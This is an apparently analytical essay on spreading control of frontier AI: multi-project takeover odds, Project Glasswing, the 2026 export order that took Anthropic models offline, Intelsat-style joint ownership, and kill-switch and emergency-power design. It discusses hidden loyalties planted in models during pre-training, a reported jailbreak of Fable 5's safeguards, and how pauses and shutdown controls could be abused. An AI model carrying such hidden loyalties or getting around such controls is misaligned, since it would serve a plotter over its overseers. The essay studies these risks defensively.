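| Everyone | Lowest | Highest for weapons, negligible for most other capabilities |

The two risks move in opposite directions as the number of projects grows. To illustrate, suppose that each project's leader has a 5% chance of attempting a takeover, that every other project has a 50% chance of stopping the attempt, and that each project again has a 10% chance of losing its weights. These probabilities are invented and assumed to be independent.

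| Number of projects | At least one takeover succeeds | At least one project loses its weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 10% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 19% |
| 3 | 3.7% | 27% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 41% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 65% |

A second project hardly reduces the risk of a takeover, because it stops only half of all attempts and its own leader might attempt one. Most of the benefit comes from adding a third, fourth and fifth project, but with that many projects, theft of the model weights is much more likely. Whether five projects are better than one therefore depends on how much harm a thief could do with the weights.

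The harm from wide access to AI varies with the capability, so Forethought recommends different access for each. Few people should be able to use AI to design weapons, and several government bodies should watch those who do. The people who secure critical systems should be the first to get AI that can hack. Employees and auditors should both have access to AI that does AI research, since they may need it to detect hidden loyalties. Almost everyone could have AI that gives strategic advice, which would do little harm if widely available but could give a single user a great advantage if no one else had it.

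### Who chose the partners in Project Glasswing?

Anthropic faced this choice with a model called Claude Mythos. Nolan (2026) reported in April that the company thought the unreleased model might make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a preview to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years.

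By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on a partner's software had to be potentially catastrophic, and each new partner also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic estimated that for most partners such an attack could affect more than 100 million people.

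The criteria are sensible, but Anthropic wrote them and decided who met them. Some launch partners, including Amazon, Google and Broadcom, had business ties to the company. No legislature, court or outside AI auditor was on the list. The partners used Mythos through Anthropic's or a cloud company's service, without receiving the weights. Glasswing therefore spread the ability to find and repair flaws, which makes a takeover by hacking harder, but it left Anthropic in control of the model.

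In June the US government took over part of the decision by using its export control powers to suspend all access to Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. After two weeks of negotiations, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to trusted cyber defenders while Fable 5 stayed offline, as Constantin (2026) reported in *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*. A successor, Fable 5.1, became available to the public on 1 September. mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos* describes it as the same model as the restricted Mythos 5.1, with stricter safeguards.

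In October Anthropic moved its Glasswing partners into a programme with three levels of access that security teams can apply to join. This is more open than inviting partners, but Anthropic still runs the programme. In April the company suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually take over this kind of work. Such a body could also reserve places for auditors and legislatures' technical staff, who have no critical software of their own but need to know what the model can do.

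### Safeguards for a central project

If a government merges the projects, Forethought wants legislative committees, courts and, ideally, allied countries to oversee the merged project. Each would need its own way to stop it. A legislature could refuse to fund it, a court could forbid an unlawful use, and an ally could withhold chips or staff. Several offices that all answered to the president would add much less protection.

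Contracts could give a company and a government vetoes over each other. If a government hired a company to build the central system, the contract might let the government stop a dangerous training run and let the company refuse to remove the rule that its models must obey the law. A president who wanted that rule removed would need the company's agreement. If the state owned the project, there would be no second party to refuse, so Forethought prefers a partnership with private companies to nationalisation. But the company's veto depends on courts to enforce it, and a government can also use its other powers to put pressure on a company, as the export control order to Anthropic shows.

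Allies can also hold vetoes. Forethought cites the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which the United States and Britain promised not to use the atomic bomb against anyone else without each other's consent. Britain formally consented to its use against Japan in 1945 and gave up the veto in 1948. By then the United States had bombs and Britain had none, so Britain had little power to keep the veto.

Another safeguard is to let many companies adapt the central project's models and compete to sell them. Forethought describes a strict version in which the project could do only safety testing and pre-training, the initial stage that gives a model its general abilities. It would have to share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would finish the training and find customers. No seller could charge monopoly prices. But every product would be built on the same model, so a loyalty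 hidden in it during pre-training might carry over to all of them.

Competition between projects is also harder to abolish than a rule. A company that stops selling its best models loses customers to its rivals, whereas the leaders of a central project may be able to change the rule that requires it to share. Regulators could instead keep several projects and limit how far ahead any of them gets. Forethought suggests, among other measures, making the leading project sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model.

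### Joint control on the Intelsat model

Several countries could jointly own a central project, which would give allies votes as well as the right to inspect it. Forethought's preferred model is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded it in 1964, and its satellites covered every continent by 1969.

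Under the 2026 proposal, nine founding countries would ban large training runs outside the project. They are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would own 52%, and the other eight would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that agreed not to train frontier models. The project would sell the remaining 23% to other countries and to companies, but companies would get no votes. The table compares this with the voting rules in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

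| | Intelsat, 1964 | Proposed AI project |
|---|---|---|
| US share of the votes | 60.1%, with a guaranteed minimum of 50.5% | 52% |
| Ordinary decisions | The US could decide alone | The US could decide alone |
| Major decisions | The US plus 12.5% of votes from others, falling to 8.5% after 60 days on some matters | Two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders |
| Who did the technical work | Companies under contract | Companies under contract |

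Major decisions in the AI project would include the model's rules of behaviour, its deployment and any release of its weights. The United States could block any of these decisions but would need at least five other founders to approve one. The nine founders together would own 67%, barely above two-thirds, so if one refused, the others would probably need votes from countries outside the group.

Selling shares to companies could weaken this protection. If companies bought the whole 23% and the votes on those shares disappeared, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%. That would give it two-thirds of the votes by itself, and only the rule about founders would still protect the allies. The treaty could avoid this by fixing the American share of votes at 52%, whoever bought the other shares.

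Forethought also proposes physical protection in case the United States tries to take full control. Half the computing power would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of all nine would have access to kill switches for the data centres. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree to decrypt them, so the United States could not decrypt a stored copy alone. But troops who seized a working data centre might be able to copy the decrypted weights from its computers unless an ally used a kill switch in time.

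Intelsat's history gives reason to hope that a dominant country will share control. The United States could have built the satellite network alone, but it chose to work with partners to win over other countries during the Cold War. Most decisions were unanimous. From 1973, new agreements capped the American vote at 40%.

The United States accepted later renegotiation partly because everyone expected its technical lead to shrink. If its lead in AI grew instead, it would have less reason to give up votes. It does depend on allies more for AI than it did for satellites, because the most advanced chips come from Taiwan and the machines for making them come from the Netherlands. But it might stop needing those allies once it owned enough chips. Forethought also concedes that such a small group of founders is unjust to most of the world's population.

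### A division among four kinds of actor

Giving votes to governments still leaves out companies and the public. In *The Digital Gorilla* (February 2026), Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet propose checks and balances among four kinds of actor: people, the state, enterprises and certain advanced AI systems. They count AI systems separately because such systems already screen job applicants, approve loans and make financial trades with little human involvement. Counting them separately doesn't imply that they are conscious or should have rights.

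The scheme tracks five kinds of power among these actors: economic, epistemic (over what people know), narrative (over how they understand events), authoritative and physical. Suppose a welfare agency uses a company's AI to decide claims. The state keeps its formal authority, but the company and its system now influence who gets money. If a claimant appeals, there may be no official who can explain the decision, although courts expect officials to give reasons. The scheme helps show who has lost power and where to add a check, such as a right to have a person reconsider the claim.

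Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues want many centres of authority that restrain one another, as in a federal constitution. But counting AI systems as a separate actor could be misleading when one person commands them. For example, a company and an AI system that obeys its chief executive do not restrain each other. The proposal also assumes a liberal democracy with a market economy, so it offers little help where one party already controls the courts and the companies.

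### What open weights spread

Publishing a model's weights goes further than any of these arrangements, because it lets anyone with suitable computers run the model. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argues that people with the full version of a powerful model have far more power than people who can use it only through a restricted service. On this view, rules that keep the weights inside a few companies give those companies an advantage even over the governments that regulate them. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, but he objects to letting a few companies decide who can work at the frontier and which research is allowed.

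Open weights let outsiders study a model for hidden loyalties, adapt it, and keep using it after its maker withdraws it. The June order that took Fable 5 offline could not have switched off copies that people had already downloaded. But nobody can recall an open model that turns out to be dangerous, and users can remove its safeguards by training it further. Open release is therefore a very bad way to spread weapons design, though it works well for strategic advice.

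Publishing a model's weights doesn't distribute the computing power needed to run it. If a company can run a million copies and a newspaper can afford ten, the company still has 100,000 times as much AI labour. The company may also have a better model that it hasn't published. Cheaper training lets more groups reach a given level of ability, but the largest investors can use the same savings to train more capable models.

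Decentralised training splits the training of one model among computers in different places, often with different owners. No single owner then has enough computing power to train the model alone, and each can withdraw their machines. But whoever writes the training code and chooses the data still decides what the model learns. If that group also keeps the finished weights, the other participants have supplied machines without gaining control of the model.

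### When separate projects are not separate checks

Several projects restrain one another only if their leaders can make different decisions. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg each control most of the votes in their companies, so a secret bargain between them would not need the support of independent directors. But rivals usually have good reasons to expose each other, and two companies that are each controlled by one person are still safer than a single such company.

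A shared superior is more dangerous. Suppose a head of government can command all five projects in the earlier calculation and has a 5% chance of attempting a takeover. None of the projects would resist, so the risk of a successful takeover would rise from 1.6% to at least 5%, as if there were only one project. The chance of a theft would stay at 41%, because there would still be five projects to secure.

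In April 2025 all the frontier developers were in the United States, according to Forethought. Projects in several countries would protect better against any one head of government, because a president can't lawfully give orders to a company whose staff, chips and weights are abroad. But they would also create a race between governments, and no regulator has authority over governments. If the projects are all in one country, the protection depends on whether the courts and the legislature will support a company that refuses the president's order.

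## How emergencies and rule changes undo shared authority

Courts and legislators may have to side with the president if the law lets him suspend the normal rules in an emergency, or if he has persuaded enough people to change them. The head of an AI company can likewise try to suspend or change the rules of a council or board. It matters who may start a suspension or rule change, who must agree to it, how long it lasts and who can end it.

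### The Roman dictatorship

The Roman Republic's two consuls could veto each other. When a crisis required a single commander, one consul named a dictator, usually on the Senate's advice. The dictator outranked both consuls, but he had one task, such as fighting a particular enemy or holding an election, and at most six months to do it. The Senate still supervised him to some extent, and at least some dictators faced prosecution after they left office.

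The Romans stopped appointing dictators around 200 BC. Sulla, a general who had just won a civil war, revived the office in 82 BC without its limits, and Julius Caesar later extended his own dictatorship in steps.

| | Early dictators | Sulla | Caesar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who started it | A consul, usually on the Senate's advice | An assembly, after Sulla's army had won | Caesar's allies |
| Task | One specific job | Remaking the laws of the state | Elections at first, then almost anything |
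| Length | Six months at most | No limit | Eleven days, then a year, then ten years, then life |
| How it ended | The dictator resigned | Sulla resigned by choice | Senators killed him in 44 BC |

Under Rome's old rules, a consul had little to gain from inventing an emergency, because he would have to take orders from the dictator he named. But Sulla and Caesar held their dictatorships with the backing of their own armies, so the people who formally granted them the power could not refuse. The law professors Levinson and Balkin point out that Rome separated the institution that declared an emergency from the person who used the emergency powers, and that the United States has followed a very different pattern.

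An American president can declare a national emergency and use the powers it brings. The emergency expires after a year unless the president, who benefits from those powers, renews it. Congress can end it over the president's veto only with a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Presidents kept renewing the emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 for more than four decades.

### The June order to Anthropic

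The export control order that took two of Anthropic's models offline in June 2026 had the same weakness. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon forbidding access by any foreign national. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it cut off everyone within hours. The government said someone had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that made the model usable as a cyber weapon. Anthropic said the method revealed only minor flaws that other companies' public models could also find.

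No judge or legislator had to agree that the danger was real. The Commerce Department imposed the ban, and its secretary, Howard Lutnick, lifted it 18 days later, as the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports. Anthropic could have gone to court but chose to cooperate, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026).

The administration was also fighting Anthropic in court over a Pentagon blacklist, and it reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. This doesn't prove bad faith, but an outside decision-maker would have made the order easier to trust. The think tank CEPA argues that the shutdown hurt people using the models to defend against cyberattacks.

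### How presidents outlast their term limits

Leaders can undo shared authority without an emergency by changing the rules. In *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020) studied what happened when presidents reached their constitutional term limits. Across 106 countries from 2000 to August 2018, they found 234 times when a president's final permitted term was due to end.

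Versteeg and colleagues counted 60 attempts to stay in power on 234 occasions, or about a quarter. They put the share at about a third among presidents who reached the end of their term, presumably because some presidents left early. Outside the strongest democracies, the share was about half. Forty of the 60 attempts succeeded.

| Main method | Whose cooperation the president needed | Attempts | Successes |
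|---|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | Usually a large majority of legislators, the voters, or both | 40 | 25 |
| Adopt a new constitution and restart the count | Whoever approves the new constitution | 5 | 5 |
| Have judges reinterpret the limit | The highest court | 6 | 5 |
| Install a loyal successor | The successor, and the voters | 6 | 2 |
| Delay the election | Officials and judges who accept the delay | 3 | 3 |

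None of the presidents simply ignored the constitution. Versteeg and colleagues think this is because a term limit is so clear that anyone can tell when a president has broken it. A leader who wants to look law-abiding therefore has to change the rule or find a way around it.

Twelve of the 15 failed amendments ran into unexpected popular resistance. In Paraguay in 2017, after the president's coalition got an amendment through the Senate, protesters set fire to part of the Congress building. The president withdrew within weeks. In Burkina Faso in 2014, prominent allies deserted the president, tens of thousands of people protested, and the army forced him out. Two other amendments, in Zambia and Nigeria, failed because the president's own party turned against him.

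Courts stopped only one attempt, in Colombia in 2010. President Álvaro Uribe had an approval rating as high as 90% by some reports, but he accepted the ruling and stepped down. In 30% of the successful attempts, courts helped the president stay in office.

Courts may be stronger than this evidence suggests, because a president who expects the judges to stop him may never try. The same is true of term limits. Jerry Rawlings, a former president of Ghana, admitted that he had wanted to stay on but didn't try because he knew he would fail. Versteeg and colleagues rightly don't count him among the attempts, so the one-in-three failure rate leaves out some of the good that the limits did.

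### China changed the rule and Russia kept it

In late February 2018, China's Communist Party published constitutional amendments, one of which removed the president's limit of two five-year terms. That limit would have required Xi Jinping to step down in 2023. The legislature passed the amendments two weeks later with 2,958 votes in favour and two against. Versteeg and colleagues left the case out of their figures because Xi's term had not yet ended.

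China's presidential term limit was so clear that the Communist Party removed it by constitutional amendment instead of ignoring it, as the government routinely does with the constitution's promise of free speech. Xi's opponents could see the change coming but could not stop it, because they had only two weeks, no free press and no party of their own. The limit also did not apply to Xi's more powerful posts as head of the party and of the armed forces.

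Vladimir Putin kept most of his actual authority while Russia obeyed the letter of its ban on more than two consecutive presidential terms. When his second term ended in 2008, Dmitry Medvedev succeeded him and Putin became prime minister. Medvedev had the formal authority to dismiss him but did not use it, and Putin returned as president in 2012.

Relying on a loyal successor was risky, because the successor might enjoy the job and refuse to take orders. Four of the six presidents who relied mainly on this approach failed. An AI company's former chair could face less risk if the company's systems still obeyed him, since a successor who tried to break away would have no staff to command.

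Dixon and Landau (2020), in *Constitutional End Games*, argue that would-be authoritarian leaders are more likely to obey a term limit if it makes them leave only temporarily, because they can hope to return, and that the break gives rivals time to grow stronger. Russia fits the first claim but not the second. If a rotation system lets a chair return for another turn, its rules need to ensure that someone else actually governs in the meantime.

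### What an AI council can do in minutes

The strongest reason for emergency powers is that a council may not be able to meet in time. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter control of AI, warns that a developer who notices a serious problem in another company's system could need hours or days to reach the right people. Suppose each of seven council members independently has a 50% chance of answering an alarm within ten minutes. There is a 50% chance that at least four will answer in that time, but a 99% chance that at least one will.

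A rival's breakthrough is less urgent than a cyberattack, because training a model in response takes weeks or months, and a council can meet within a day. A breakthrough is also a much better pretext for taking power, because the company's leader may be the only person who has seen the evidence, and the proposed remedy is usually to give the leader more authority. Emergency rules should therefore cover attacks and leave breakthroughs to the council.

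| Safeguard | How it works | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-agreed response | Staff or software take a listed step when a listed event occurs | Nobody foresaw the event, or someone fakes it |
| One-person pause | Any member can stop a system, but only several can restart it | A captured member stops something people need |
| Automatic expiry | An emergency power ends on a set date | Whoever holds the power keeps renewing it |
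| Later review | A separate body examines what happened and can punish abuse | The holder destroys the records or refuses to leave |

Pre-agreed responses work best when the trigger is something a machine can measure, such as model weights leaving the company's network. Proposed laws rely on triggers that are harder to judge. Anthropic's draft federal bill would let the government block a model that poses an imminent threat of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, or of more than a billion dollars in damage, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). Those thresholds are exact, but someone still has to forecast whether a model would cause that much harm. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* makes a similar criticism of three Californian and federal proposals, none of which was law in late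 November.

A bipartisan House bill introduced in July would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown and would require developers to keep the ability to carry one out, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* (2026). Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) reports that the British government has rejected a similar power because blocking a model in Britain would do little if people could still use it elsewhere. That objection is much weaker where the developer is based, since a shutdown there can stop every copy that runs on the developer's servers.

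### One person to stop, several to restart

Software companies already sell tools that let one person stop AI agents. An operator using one from Salesforce's MuleSoft can halt a single request or a whole company's account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). An AI council could similarly let any one member stop a dangerous model but require four votes to restart it. If restarting took five votes, three captured members could keep the model offline for good.

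If seven people can each pause a model, there is a good chance that at least one will abuse the power, so each pause should do limited damage. The rules might require the council to meet within three days of a pause, and bar any member whose pause it rejects from pausing the model again for a year. Even if all seven members abused the power, users would lose at most 21 days of access a year. If the council fails to meet, the model should stay off. Otherwise, a chair could end a pause by cancelling the meeting.

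Stopping a system can also help someone seize power. A plotter might pause the AI that auditors use to read the company's records, or the AI that protects a rival's network. The Roman principle applies here too, so a member who pauses a system should have no say in what replaces it, and stopping a system that guards against abuse should require several people's approval. An opinion article in CyberScoop objects that mandatory off switches would give attackers new weaknesses to exploit. This real danger is another reason to limit what one stolen password can turn off.

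### Powers that run out

Emergency powers should end automatically if they let a person do more than stop a system, such as use an unreleased model to fight off an attack without the usual approvals. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* describes a proposal from researchers to build expiry into the hardware, using AI chips that carry a licence a regulator might have to renew periodically. This would give the regulator great power, so renewal should require approval from several institutions.

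In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the law professor Bruce Ackerman proposes an expiry rule that makes it hard to renew emergency powers routinely. The president could act alone for a week or two, after which a majority of Congress could extend the emergency for two months. The next extension would take 60% of the votes, the one after that 70%, and every later one 80%. On a council of seven, the successive extensions would need four, five, five and then six votes. After six months, any two members could end the emergency by refusing to extend it.

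Someone must also be able to enforce the expiry of emergency powers. Tunisia's 2014 constitution barred amendments to presidential term limits and let a constitutional court review an emergency after 30 days. But politicians had still not set up the court when President Kais Saied claimed emergency powers and suspended parliament in 2021. He kept the powers, and a new constitution replaced the 2014 one in 2022. The new constitution also had a two-term limit, but the episode shows how a leader can use an emergency to get around rules that nobody may amend.

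Albert and Roznai, in *Emergency Unamendability*, ask whether constitutions should forbid amendments during an emergency, as some do. A ban stops leaders from using the crisis to amend the constitution for their own benefit, but it keeps honest officials from fixing a rule that the crisis has shown to be dangerous. During an emergency, an AI council could allow rule changes that add a check and postpone any that remove one.

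### Changing the rules without gaining from it

In 2015, Rwandan voters approved an amendment that limited future presidents to two five-year terms but first gave the incumbent, Paul Kagame, another seven-year term. He could then serve two more terms under the new limit and stay until 2034. By contrast, the US Constitution delays any change in congressional pay until after the next election, so legislators can't immediately raise their own salaries.

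An AI council could delay changes to its own rules, such as a longer turn for the chair or a lower threshold for copying model weights, until the current chair and a majority of the members had left. Outsiders also need to see proposed changes in time to object. Until October 2026, they could not read the full rules for amending Anthropic's trust.

Kouroutakis, in *The Rotation of Power in Constitutional Democracies*, warns that leaders can entrench themselves through a series of individually lawful steps. A council could lengthen the chair's term in one year, give the chair control of hiring in the next, and make the auditor report to the chair in the third, without ever voting to abolish rotation. Someone should judge each change together with the earlier ones.

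### Can a determined leader remove any safeguard?

The most serious objection to all these rules is that a leader with enough support can remove them, so they stop only leaders who were not much of a threat. Two-thirds of the presidents who tried to stay past their term limits succeeded, and Xi Jinping needed only two weeks to remove China's presidential term limit.

But many leaders can do harm and can still be stopped. Paraguay's president needed a public vote in each chamber, which gave protesters time to organise before he gave up. In the stepping-down model, a delay that slightly cut a leader's chance of success could be enough to make leaving the better choice. A clear rule also removes the excuse of a misunderstanding. If an executive asks engineers to disable a rule requiring approval from three of five people, they can see what he wants while they can still refuse.

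Exposure helps only if somebody can act on it. Protesters in Burkina Faso succeeded partly because the army abandoned the president, which an army of obedient machines would not have done. Delay could even favour an AI company's leader, who might end a 90-day notice period much stronger than the people trying to stop him if AI greatly sped up research. During any notice period, the company should need outside approval to start a large training run or move its model weights.
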